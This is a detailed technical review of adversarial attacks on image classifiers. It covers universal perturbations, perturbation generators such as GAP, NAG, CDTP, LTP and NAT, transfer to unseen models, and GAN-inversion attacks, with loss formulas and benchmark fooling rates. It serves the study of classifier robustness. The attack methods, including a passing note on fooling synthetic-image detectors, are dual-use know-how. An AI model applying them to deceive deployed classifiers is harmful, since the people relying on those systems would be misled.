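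Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a perturbation v = 0 and go through 10,000 training images, ten per class. If v already changes the label of an image x, they skip it. Otherwise they find the smallest extra change that would flip the label of x + v, add it to v, and project the result back inside the size limit. They repeat this until v fools enough of the 10,000 images.

The perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Each limit is about 4 per cent of the corresponding norm of a typical ImageNet image. Under the L-infinity limit, the fooling rate on 50,000 new images ranged from 77.8 per cent for the classifier VGG-19 to 93.7 per cent for VGG-F.

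A random pattern with an L2 length of 2,000 fooled only 10 per cent of images on one network, while the universal perturbation fooled 85 per cent. To explain the gap, the researchers computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the top 100 directions fooled nearly 38 per cent of new images. The classifier therefore seems to be vulnerable along directions that many images share, and the iterative method searches for the best of them.

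### What a generator adds

A generator replaces this special procedure with ordinary network training. The attacker can then change the loss to get a targeted attack, or change the input to get a perturbation that depends on the image. With random inputs, one network can also supply many different universal perturbations. Speed matters less here than it did for AdvGAN, because adding a finished universal perturbation to an image takes almost no computation, whichever method produced it.

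Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained an early generator of this kind, which turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. On held-out images, the generator beat the iterative method on all six networks under the L-infinity limit, by as little as 0.2 percentage points, but the iterative method did better on four of the six under the L2 limit. Hayes and Danezis nonetheless claim that their generator consistently beats the iterative method.

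### GAP: one design for universal and image-dependent attacks

Omid Poursaeed and three colleagues introduced GAP in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. For a universal perturbation, they draw a single image-sized pattern Z of random pixel values and feed it to the generator G throughout training, so the output G(Z) changes only when G's weights change. After training, the attacker can save the final output and discard the generator. For an image-dependent perturbation, the generator takes the image x as input instead, so the attacker has to keep the generator.

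GAP enforces the norm bound by multiplying the generator's output by

min(1, ε / ‖G(Z)‖)

where ε is the limit. Suppose ε is 10 in L-infinity and the largest pixel change in the output is 40. The factor is then 0.25, so the change of 40 becomes 10 and a change of 4 elsewhere becomes 1. This keeps the pattern's proportions, but one extreme pixel weakens all the others. Clipping, which *The Power of Many* (2025) uses in a generator for hardening classifiers, would cut the 40 to 10 and leave the 4 alone. Either way the limit is strict, whereas AdvGAN's hinge loss only makes large perturbations costly.

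The loss depends on H, the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a chosen label, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives that label. The three versions are:

- untargeted: −log H(true label)
- untargeted, by way of the least likely label: log H(label the classifier finds least likely for x)
- targeted: log H(target label t)

Training minimises whichever loss the attacker picks. The first loss pushes the picture away from its true label, and the other two pull it towards a wrong one. Poursaeed and colleagues report that the two untargeted versions perform about equally well, though a Carlini-Wagner-style loss did best on the Inception-v3 classifier. *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) reports a bigger difference on pictures of materials and surfaces, where a GAP variant labelled "llc" (presumably "least likely class") had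 significantly lower fooling rates than the other variant tested.

These are GAP's fooling rates for untargeted universal perturbations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in per cent, next to the figures that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published:

| Limit | Target model | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9 | 84.5 |
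| L2, 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5 | 88.5 |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1 | 77.8 |
| L-infinity, 10 | Inception | 82.7 | 78.9 |

GAP leads in five rows, but the last one compares different networks, Inception-v3 for GAP and the older GoogLeNet for the iterative method. GAP did clearly worse on ResNet-152, the deepest network in the table. *FG-UAP* (2022) lists even lower rates for GAP on residual networks, 62.8 per cent on ResNet-50 and 59.2 on ResNet-152, so the weakness is probably real.

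Image-dependent perturbations should be at least as strong as universal ones, since a generator could output the same pattern for every image. On Inception-v3 they were much stronger, with a fooling rate of 98.3 per cent at a limit of 10. On VGG-19 the rate was 84.1 per cent, a modest gain. On VGG-16 it was 80.8 per cent, almost 3 points below the universal perturbation, which suggests that training had not produced the best possible generator. Raising the limit to 13 increased the VGG-16 rate to 88.5 per cent, and lowering the limit to 7 reduced the rate to 66.9 per cent.

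Targeted universal perturbations are harder to make because one pattern has to push every image towards the same label. On Inception-v3 with a limit of 10, GAP reached the chosen label on 52.0 per cent of images, averaged over ten random target classes. The image-dependent version reached 89.1 per cent.

Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked FCN-8s, a network that labels each pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. In the targeted test, a single perturbation had to make the network output the same false label map for every photograph, and the score is the percentage of pixels that match this map. In the untargeted test, the score is mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct map assign to that class,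 divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Mean IoU is the average over all classes, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Test on Cityscapes (per cent) | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, universal, GAP | 79.5 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Targeted, universal, earlier iterative method | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Targeted, image-dependent, GAP | 87.0 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
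| Untargeted, universal, GAP (mean IoU) | 12.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Untargeted, image-dependent, GAP (mean IoU) | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

GAP and the iterative method score within about one point of each other throughout. The targeted scores probably overstate how well both work, because most street scenes have road at the bottom, and if the false map does too, the network's normal output already matches it there. The untargeted results still leave little doubt that the attack works, since a mean IoU of 4 per cent makes the output useless. The main achievement is that nearly the same design worked on two quite different tasks.

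### NAG: many perturbations from one generator

GAP's universal attack trains on a single noise pattern and yields a single perturbation. In *NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation), Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues wanted a generator that turns each new random vector into a different perturbation. They argue that one perturbation reveals little about how many weaknesses a classifier has, and that a larger sample might help explain why perturbations transfer between models. They add that adversarial training needs many examples and should work better if they are varied.

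Some evidence supports the last reason. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images with perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell only from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent, and after a second round it was 80.0 per cent. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that networks trained this way overfit to a fixed set of perturbations.

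NAG's generator takes ten random numbers z and outputs a perturbation δ. A final tanh function, scaled by 10, keeps every pixel change between −10 and 10. The loss is the sum of a fooling term and a diversity term, with equal weight. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives its original label after the perturbation. The fooling term is

L_fool = −log(1 − q)

If q is 0.9, the term is 2.3, and if q falls to 0.1, it is about 0.1.

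The fooling term alone would be satisfied by a generator that ignores z and always outputs the same strong perturbation. To prevent this, each training step takes a batch of images and generates one perturbation per image. It then shuffles the perturbations so that every image also gets a different one, δ′, and compares the classifier's two outputs:

L_div = −Σ d(f(x + δ), f(x + δ′))

The sum runs over the batch, f gives the probabilities of all labels, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two outputs are the same and 1 when they have no label in common. Lowering L_div therefore pushes perturbations to cause different errors on the same picture, but doesn't directly require them to look different. It probably also helps with fooling, because two perturbations that both keep the original label produce outputs with a distance close to 0.

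With 10,000 training images and an L-infinity limit of 10, these are the fooling rates in per cent, averaged over 100 perturbations for each network:

| Target model | NAG | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| CaffeNet | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2 | 84.0 |

NAG also reached 86.6 per cent on ResNet-50, for which there is no iterative result. Rates for perturbations from the same generator have a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.8 points, so the differences on VGG-F and VGG-16 are negligible. With more training data, the rate on ResNet-152 rose from 61.5 per cent with 1,000 images to 91.2 per cent with 50,000.

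The evidence for diversity is weaker than the evidence for the fooling rates. On VGG-F, 257 labels covered 95 per cent of the classifier's predictions under NAG's perturbations, compared with 173 under the iterative method. A perfect classifier on unaltered images would need 950 labels to cover the same share, so both attacks push most pictures towards a minority of labels. Mopuri and colleagues averaged NAG's count over ten perturbations and do not say whether they did the same for the iterative method. If they did not, some of the difference comes from the averaging.

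They also moved in a straight line between two codes z. The perturbation changed smoothly, and the fooling rate stayed between 87.3 and 88.2 per cent. This shows that the codes in between also produce effective perturbations, but a generator whose outputs were all nearly identical would give equally steady rates. The paper does not include a run without the diversity term, which would have been a better test. Hayes and Danezis had no such term, and their generator still produced distinct perturbations, though they strongly resembled one another.

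The two groups also disagree about whether the iterative method already produces varied perturbations. Mopuri and colleagues say that repeated runs produce very similar ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call theirs diverse because the normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.1. They could both be right, because two perturbations with the same texture in slightly different positions look alike but have a small inner product.

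### Why untargeted losses need care

The obvious untargeted loss is the classifier's cross-entropy, which the attacker tries to raise, but it has no upper limit. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of pictures that favor different perturbations, and training can raise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong about a few of them. Mummadi and colleagues call this a "winner-takes-all tendency".

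A short calculation shows how much the choice of loss matters. Take three pictures whose original label has a probability of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0001 after the perturbation, and suppose that a wrong label leads in the last two. The table gives each picture's pull on the perturbation, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the original label's raw score:

| Loss | Probability 0.9 (not fooled) | 0.1 (fooled) | 0.0001 (fooled) |
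|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy capped at 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy capped at 1.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| GAP, log taken per picture | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| NAG's fooling term | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Margin loss with κ = 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain cross-entropy, an image that already fools the classifier completely has ten times as much influence on the perturbation as one that does not fool it at all. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a value β, so an image has no further influence once its loss reaches β. In tests on Inception-v3 with five random sets of training images, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap. Mummadi and colleagues set their cap at −log 0.2, or about 1.6, so lowering the correct label's probability below 0.2 brings no further gain. Hayes and Danezis use a margin loss like AdvGAN's, which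 stops at zero once the label changes. The iterative method avoids the problem because it skips images that already fool the classifier.

NAG's fooling term cannot fall below zero, and an image's influence on training shrinks as q falls. Mopuri and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but their formula largely avoids it.

GAP's untargeted loss is less clear. Its logarithm slows the growth of the loss without stopping it, and Poursaeed and colleagues say only that this loss gives good results. They write the formula for one picture and do not say whether they take the logarithm before or after averaging over a batch. If they take it before, the loss gives more weight to pictures that do not yet fool the classifier, as in the table. If they take it after, the logarithm only rescales the whole training step, and the pictures in a batch have the same relative weights as under plain cross-entropy.

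By contrast, the targeted loss, log H(t), falls without limit as the target's probability approaches 1, whereas plain cross-entropy towards the target stops at zero. If the logarithm were taken for each picture separately, pictures that had already reached the target would influence training most. The least-likely-label version has the same flaw, so for both losses it would be safer to average the cross-entropy over the pictures before taking the logarithm.

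### Universal perturbations without a generator

With a suitable loss, the attacker may not need a generator. Shafahi and colleagues train the perturbation's pixels directly, using gradient steps on batches of images. On VGG-16, this cut accuracy from 70.9 to 22.5 per cent in 953 seconds, while the iterative method took 6,076 seconds to cut it to 36.0 per cent.

Later methods that optimise the pixels directly overtook both generators, GAP and NAG. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) uses a loss that clamps the classifier's raw scores to balance the training images, and found that plain cross-entropy gave lower fooling rates overall. *FG-UAP* reports fooling rates on VGG-16 of 98.5 per cent for its own method, 94.3 for the 2020 method, 83.7 for GAP and 77.6 for NAG. On ResNet-152, the two newer methods reached 95.6 and 90.1 per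 cent respectively. For a single universal perturbation, GAP's and NAG's early lead over the iterative method therefore seems to have come from better training, which does not require a generator.

The value of a generator for defence is also uncertain. Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers against a single universal perturbation, which they updated at every step as the classifier changed. Under attack, their AlexNet was 42.0 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 3.9 per cent for a normally trained one, but its accuracy on clean images was about 7 points lower. Keeping the perturbation up to date may matter more than having a variety of perturbations. Mopuri and colleagues suggest using NAG for adversarial training but did not test it.

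### Which of these systems are GANs

A GAN in the strict sense trains a discriminator alongside its generator, as AdvGAN does. GAP, NAG and the network by Hayes and Danezis train only a generator, using a target classifier whose weights stay frozen. Mopuri and colleagues describe NAG as inspired by GANs, with the classifier in the discriminator's place, and consider it an advantage that only one network has to learn. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also describes NAG as GAN-inspired. The "generative adversarial" in GAP's name refers to generating adversarial perturbations.

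Unlike a discriminator, a frozen classifier provides no information about whether a picture looks real, so in GAP and NAG only the norm bound keeps the perturbation faint. A discriminator for universal perturbations would need a collection of effective ones to compare with the generator's output, and NAG starts with none. The claim that NAG models the "distribution" of perturbations is therefore too strong. The paper defines the set of all perturbations within the norm bound that fool the classifier, and the training rewards outputs that belong to this set and cause varied errors. The loss does not require the generator to cover the whole set or to produce each kind of perturbation in any particular proportion.

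Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminative loss to GAP and reported "sub-optimal results", but gave no figures. But Xiao and colleagues found that the GAN term raised AdvGAN's success rate on MNIST. Both findings may hold because the tasks differ. AdvGAN can fit each perturbation to its digit, whereas a universal perturbation would have to look natural on thousands of unrelated photographs.

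## Perturbation generators against models the attacker has not seen

AdvGAN attacks an unknown target by dynamic distillation, which involves sending the target altered images and recording its outputs. An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Generated perturbations often transfer badly, and since 2019 several groups have changed the loss, the training images or the generator to improve transfer.

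### Why a generator overfits to one classifier

A perturbation generator learns from the gradients of a single classifier. Its loss falls whenever that classifier errs, whether the error comes from a weakness most networks share or one specific to that classifier.

How well a generator fools unseen models depends heavily on the surrogate it was trained against. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues (2019) limited pixel changes to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. A generator trained against VGG-16 fooled that model on 99.8 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs and its close relative VGG-19 on 99.4 per cent, but ResNet-152 on only 52.6 per cent. The drop was much smaller in the other direction, as a generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 95.4 per cent.

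Iterative attacks have the same problem. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made FGSM examples on ResNet-50 that fooled that network 49.2 per cent of the time and VGG-16 54.6 per cent. Taking ten smaller steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6 per cent but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5 per cent. A generator may be slightly less prone to this, because it has to find patterns that work on thousands of pictures rather than tailor its whole search to one.

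### CDTP: training on paintings and cartoons

Naseer and colleagues' attack, which later papers call CDTP or CDA, compares the classifier's scores for the altered picture x′ with its scores for the original x. Let y be the label that the classifier f gives to x, and let dₖ be the change in the raw score of label k. The generator is trained to maximise

−log( exp(d_y) / Σₖ exp(dₖ) ), with dₖ = f(x′)ₖ − f(x)ₖ

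This is the usual cross-entropy, applied to changes in scores instead of the scores. Naseer and colleagues call it relativistic. The generator outputs a whole image, and the attacker clips every pixel to within the allowed distance of its original value. The paper calls f a discriminator, but f is a frozen classifier, as in GAP.

Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives a photograph scores of 10 for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for car. Before the perturbation has any effect, plain cross-entropy has a slope of only 0.003 with respect to the dog score, because the classifier is almost certain. The relativistic loss has a slope of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, because every dₖ starts at zero. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this slope would be 0.999. If the perturbation changes the scores to 5, 6 and 2, the plain slope rises to 0.73 and the relativistic one to more than 0.99. The relativistic loss therefore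 has about the same slope for every picture, whereas plain cross-entropy has very little for those the classifier is surest about. That should reduce the winner-takes-all tendency, although the relativistic loss has no upper limit either.

Naseer and colleagues argue that relativistic cross-entropy helps transfer because the generator learns from contrasts between two pictures, which depend less on the kind of picture. With a generator trained on paintings to fool ResNet-152, switching from plain to relativistic cross-entropy raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.2 to 87.0 per cent and on DenseNet-121 from 66.5 to 75.2 per cent. The generator trained with the plain loss already transferred well from paintings to photographs, so most of the transfer between domains must have another source, perhaps that classifiers respond to edges and textures that paintings also contain.

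The training pictures need no labels, because the classifier's own prediction serves as y. Naseer and colleagues used about 80,000 paintings and 50,000 comics images. When the generators were trained against VGG-16, the one trained on comics transferred to ResNet-152 better than the one trained on photographs, at 58.2 against 52.6 per cent. When they were trained against ResNet-152, photographs gave 95.4 per cent on VGG-16, compared with 88.9 for comics and 87.0 for paintings. Using paintings or comics instead of photographs seems to weaken the attack fairly little.

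Success rates fall much further when the surrogate classifier was trained for a different task from the target's. The abstract's rates of about 99 per cent come from generators trained against an ImageNet classifier. A stricter test used ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. At a perturbation limit of 10, the comics generator fooled ResNet-50 on 33.7 per cent of photographs and the X-ray generator on 22.0 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for random noise. The paper's conclusion reports about 88 per cent for the X-ray generator, but that is against VGG-19 at a limit of 32, where random noise alone fooled the network on 61.1 per cent.

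An attacker could in principle train the same kind of generator against other classifiers, such as detectors of synthetic images.

### LTP: pushing feature maps apart

CDTP's loss uses only the classifier's final scores. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, by Nakka and Salzmann, moves the attack to the middle of the network. A classifier's intermediate layer produces a feature map, a stack of grids called channels, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. If f_l(x) is the feature map at layer l, LTP trains the generator to maximise

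‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²

This loss does not use labels. Nakka and Salzmann expect it to transfer because they think different architectures share mid-level features. Two networks with different last layers may still detect similar stripes, corners and textures halfway through, so a perturbation that disrupts these features should affect both networks. Nakka and Salzmann support this by reporting that centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between layers, was typically above 0.75 for the layers they considered. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since two layers can respond similarly to ordinary images but differently to altered ones.

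The attacker also has to choose the layer, and the best choice depends on the surrogate. According to *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025), choosing it requires testing candidate layers on at least one other model. For VGG-16, the recommended layer is 18.

### NAT: one generator for each neuron

Nakka and Alahi examined what an LTP generator does to that layer. The generator produced nearly the same circular texture on every picture. Of the layer's 512 channels, one changed enormously, a handful changed moderately and about 424 hardly changed. The most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular patterns. The attack therefore transfers only to the extent that the target model also relies on those patterns.

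LTP's loss may encourage this concentration because it squares the differences, so shifting one value by 10 counts as much as shifting 100 values by 1. But squaring can't be the whole explanation, because BIA, an attack that instead lowers the cosine similarity between the two feature maps, also produced circular patterns.

NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron j, to maximise

‖f_lʲ(x) − f_lʲ(x′)‖²

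where f_lʲ is the single channel j. Nakka and Alahi argue that individual neurons often stand for recognisable concepts that other networks also use, and that one perturbation cannot disrupt all of them because the aims conflict. They trained all 512 generators briefly on about 3 per cent of the ImageNet training set, at 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total. They then ranked the generators by their success against DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 in full.

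The tests used VGG-16 as the surrogate, a limit of 10, 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 41 target models. Seven of the targets are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small tiles and learn how the tiles relate, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across it. These are the average fooling rates in per cent:

| Attack | 16 convolutional models | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient models |
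|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| CDTP | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| BIA | 64.8 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
| LTP | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| NAT, one attempt | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| NAT, up to ten attempts | 93.9 | 44.9 | 74.1 |

Nakka and Alahi claim a gain of over 14 per cent across models (their introduction says "cross-modal", but every test uses images). Averaged over all 41 models, NAT's first attempt reached 60.6 per cent, 14.5 percentage points more than the best baseline, LTP, at 46.1. The rows for one attempt are the fair comparison, because with ten attempts the attacker tries ten different generators and counts a success if any of them works, while the baselines had a single try.

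They also claim a gain of 4 per cent across domains. The targets were nine classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars, which averaged 90.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures. NAT's first attempt cut this to 40.9 per cent, against 44.1 for FACL, a recent attack that works on frequencies, 50.1 for LTP, 50.9 for BIA, 69.8 for GAP and 70.7 for CDTP. The lead over FACL is 3.1 points, although it appears as 4 in the abstract and 3.5 in the text. NAT had the best result on five of the nine classifiers and did clearly worse than LTP on two ResNet-50 models.

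NAT beats LTP by attacking a single neuron, which is odd because LTP was criticized for disrupting too few neurons. Much of NAT's gain on a first attempt probably comes from how it selects its generator. LTP's pattern resembles the one made by NAT's generator for neuron 241, but NAT chooses its first generator from 512 candidates by testing them on another network, DenseNet-121. LTP's only comparable choice is which layer to attack. DenseNet-121 is also one of the 41 target models, though a single model hardly affects the average.

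Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection with VGG-16 in place of DenseNet-121, and success fell by less than 2 points in each group. But they report this only for 40 attempts, where the order of the generators matters least. The same test with one attempt would be much more informative about an attacker who has no second model.

### Two changes to AdvGAN's training

Two papers from 2024 kept AdvGAN's three-part design and tried to make its examples transfer to unseen models. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because both tested against older models and used the original AdvGAN as their main generator baseline.

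*GE-AdvGAN* replaces the gradient that the fooling term sends back to the generator. At each training step, it makes ten copies of the altered picture, adds noise, converts them to frequencies, multiplies the frequencies by random factors close to 1 and converts them back. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the results and L is the classification loss, the generator receives

g = −sign( average of ∇L(xᵢ, y) )

in place of the usual gradient with respect to the altered picture. The discriminator and the hinge loss stay as they were. The reasoning behind this is that networks differ in which frequencies affect them, so a direction that still works after random changes of frequency should suit more of them.

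With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16, *GE-AdvGAN* fooled six unseen models an average of 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 for AdvGAN and 61.6 for NAA, the strongest iterative attack it was tested against. It made over 2,200 pictures a second, compared with 1.3 for NAA, excluding training time. The AdvGAN baseline looks weak, because it fooled its own surrogate only 54.7 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues had fooled the same kind of network on all 100 of their pictures under a much tighter limit. The two tests differ in their targets and training, but a well-tuned baseline should probably have done better.

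In *NODE-AdvGAN*, Xie, Wu and He (2024) changed the generator's structure. Theirs turns a clean picture into an adversarial one gradually, following a differential equation:

dh/dt = N(h, t), with h(0) = x and h(T) = x′

A small network N gives the direction of change at each moment, and in practice the generator takes five steps. This imitates an iterative attack, except that the generator learns its steps beforehand. A smoother path should fit one model's quirks less closely.

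A second version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, trains with pixel changes clipped at 10/255 and attacks with a limit of 15/255. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, AdvGAN and NODE-AdvGAN each fooled ResNet-34 45.6 per cent of the time, while NODE-AdvGAN-T fooled it 71.2 per cent of the time. On DenseNet-121 the three figures were 34.7, 40.6 and 65.9. The tighter training limit accounted for most of the improvement, and it also helped the original AdvGAN. Xie and colleagues suggest that a tight limit forces the generator to learn more essential features, but they did not test this explanation. They also chose 10/255 by measuring transfer to three models that were also targets in the final tests, and they tried only small images.

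### Generators and iterative attacks in the 2026 benchmark

The targets, perturbation limits and rival attacks differ across these papers, each of which used its own. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The targets were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformer models (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences, including adversarial training and DiffPure, which cleans a picture with a diffusion model before it is classified.

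The table below gives their average success rates, in per cent, for each group of targets. It leaves out ResNet-50, which the iterative attacks used as their surrogate. I-FGSM is repeated FGSM, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the picture shifts slightly, and OPS computes its gradients under many random transformations. DSVA is a generator trained on the features of two transformers.

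| Attack | Type | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | ViT alone | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDTP | generator | 97.8 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| LTP | generator | 99.0 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| GE-AdvGAN | generator | 86.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 51.2 |
| DSVA | generator | 90.0 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 42.1 |
| I-FGSM | iterative | 29.3 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | iterative | 49.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 31.5 |
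| MEF | iterative | 93.6 | 81.6 | 68.4 | 60.3 |
| OPS | iterative | 98.7 | 94.8 | 90.6 | 82.0 |

LTP and CDTP easily beat the simple iterative attacks and match the best ones on convolutional networks. On transformers and defended models, the best iterative attacks are stronger. LTP's average on transformers covers results ranging from 53.5 per cent on ViT to 98.4 per cent on Visformer, which Nakka and Alahi classify as a hybrid with convolutional parts.

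GE-AdvGAN compares less favourably with other generators in the benchmark than in its own paper, which did not test it against CDTP or LTP. It averaged 52.2 per cent over all 13 targets, while CDTP, published five years earlier, reached 69.6 and LTP 75.1. Wang and colleagues found similar omissions in several categories. Some newer gradient attacks, for example, do no better than an older one missing from their original tests. GE-AdvGAN has the second-highest rate of the seven generators against DiffPure, 45.3 per cent compared with 26.0 for LTP. Training on noisy copies may have made its perturbations harder to remove.

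Some of the success against defences is doubtful. Against the adversarially trained model, all seven generators scored between 38.4 and 45.7 per cent, but even I-FGSM, which barely affects most other targets, scored 39.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success and do not give the model's error rate on clean pictures. The model would probably have made most of these errors anyway. OPS scored 60.9 per cent and seems to be an exception.

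The conditions were also less equal than the shared pictures and limit suggest. The benchmark generally made examples on ResNet-50, but its table of generators doesn't specify a surrogate. Five of the seven generators did better on some other network than on ResNet-50, which would be strange if they had trained against it. LTP's results also differ sharply from those in the NAT paper, where it fooled Swin 17.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent in the benchmark. The NAT paper used a lower limit, 10 instead of 16, and may have used different surrogates and pretrained weights. The data don't show which of these matters most. Wang and colleagues did not test NAT, so the evidence that it beats LTP comes from its own paper.

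Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks across categories, partly because an attacker can combine them. GE-AdvGAN, for example, trains a generator using a frequency transformation from an iterative attack. They also ask researchers to report how much computation attacks use, because many recent iterative attacks are strong because they compute gradients for many copies of each picture. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists needing only a single forward pass as one of a generator's main advantages. LTP could still be the better choice for an attacker with millions of pictures and convolutional targets, even though OPS has the higher average.

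Targeted transfer is much harder for both kinds of attack. The best generator in the benchmark, M3D, trains against two classifiers at once and reduces the disagreement between them, so it relies less on the quirks of either. It produced the chosen label 46.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56.6 per cent for L2T, an iterative attack that learns which transformations to apply. M3D reached 32.5 per cent on ViT but only 0.2 per cent on the adversarially trained model, where OPS reached 45.2 per cent.

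## The inverter method: from an image to a latent code to a fake image

Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh objected that a classifier is unlikely to receive perturbed photographs in ordinary use. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, they search for adversarial examples among pictures that a GAN generates from codes close to the latent code of the original image x. If x is a handwritten digit, the new picture might have a thicker or fainter stroke, whereas a gradient attack would have left grey speckle.

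The attacker needs only the label that the target model f gives each image. The method therefore also works on models without gradients, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

### Training the generator and the inverter

Training needs only unlabelled pictures of the same kind as x. Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. Each code is a list of 64 normally distributed random numbers for MNIST digits, or 128 for small photographs of churches and towers.

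With the generator G finished, they train the inverter I to map pictures back to codes by minimising

E[‖G(I(x)) − x‖] + λ · E[‖z − I(G(z))‖]

with λ = 1 for images. The first average is over real pictures x. The inverter turns x into a code, the generator turns that code back into a picture, and the loss measures how far the result is from x. The second average is over random codes z, and measures how well the inverter recovers a code from the picture that G makes of it.

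The inverter needs both terms. Without the first, it would train only on generated pictures and might handle real ones badly. Zhao and colleagues include the second to keep the inverter's codes close to a normal distribution. Otherwise, the inverter could give x a code unlike any that G received in training, as long as the copy looked right. A normally distributed code of 64 numbers nearly always has a length close to √64 = 8. If the inverter gave x a code of length 20, G might produce nonsense from the codes around it, which the attack depends on.

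Wiyatno and colleagues compare this loss to the one in CycleGAN, which trains networks to translate pictures from one style to another and back. They note that, unlike in CycleGAN, the generator here finishes training before the inverter starts. The inverter therefore cannot correct the generator's faults. If no code produces a good copy of x, the first term stays high however long the inverter trains.

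On MNIST, the inverter adds two layers, of 4,096 and 1,024 units, to the critic's last hidden layer, so it reuses features that the critic learned in training. Zhao and colleagues say they had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to avoid problems such as collapse. This is slightly puzzling, because an inverter trained after the generator cannot make it collapse. The shared layers may be the reason, since a critic that is too small would also give the inverter poor features.

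### The nearest code that changes the label

The adversarial example is x* = G(z*), where

z* = the code z̃ closest to I(x) for which f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

This is an untargeted attack. Like the fooling rate, it compares the new label with the old one, so the attacker needs no labelled data.

An appendix to *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* illustrates the definition with data points that lie along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. The nearest point on the other side of the line is directly above x, but it is not on the curve, so no real data would look like that. The inverter method moves along the curve until it crosses the line, at a point that is further from x but could occur in the data.

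The definition sets no limit on how much the pixels change. It relies on nearby codes producing similar pictures, which is usually true of a well-trained GAN but not of every latent space. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020) built a classifier that also runs exactly in reverse, so it needs no trained inverter. One of their attacks shifted the classifier's internal code by an average of 0.06, compared with 23.9 for PGD, but its pictures were 9.57 from the originals in L2, compared with 1.52 for PGD. An exact inverse therefore does not guarantee that nearby codes produce similar pictures.

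### Iterative stochastic search

Zhao and colleagues give two algorithms for finding z*. Iterative stochastic search works outwards from the inverter's code:

1. Compute I(x) and f(x), and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random shifts with lengths between r and r + Δr. Add each one to I(x), generate the pictures and query f for their labels.
3. If any label differs from f(x), return the picture whose code is closest to I(x). Otherwise, increase r by Δr and repeat step 2.

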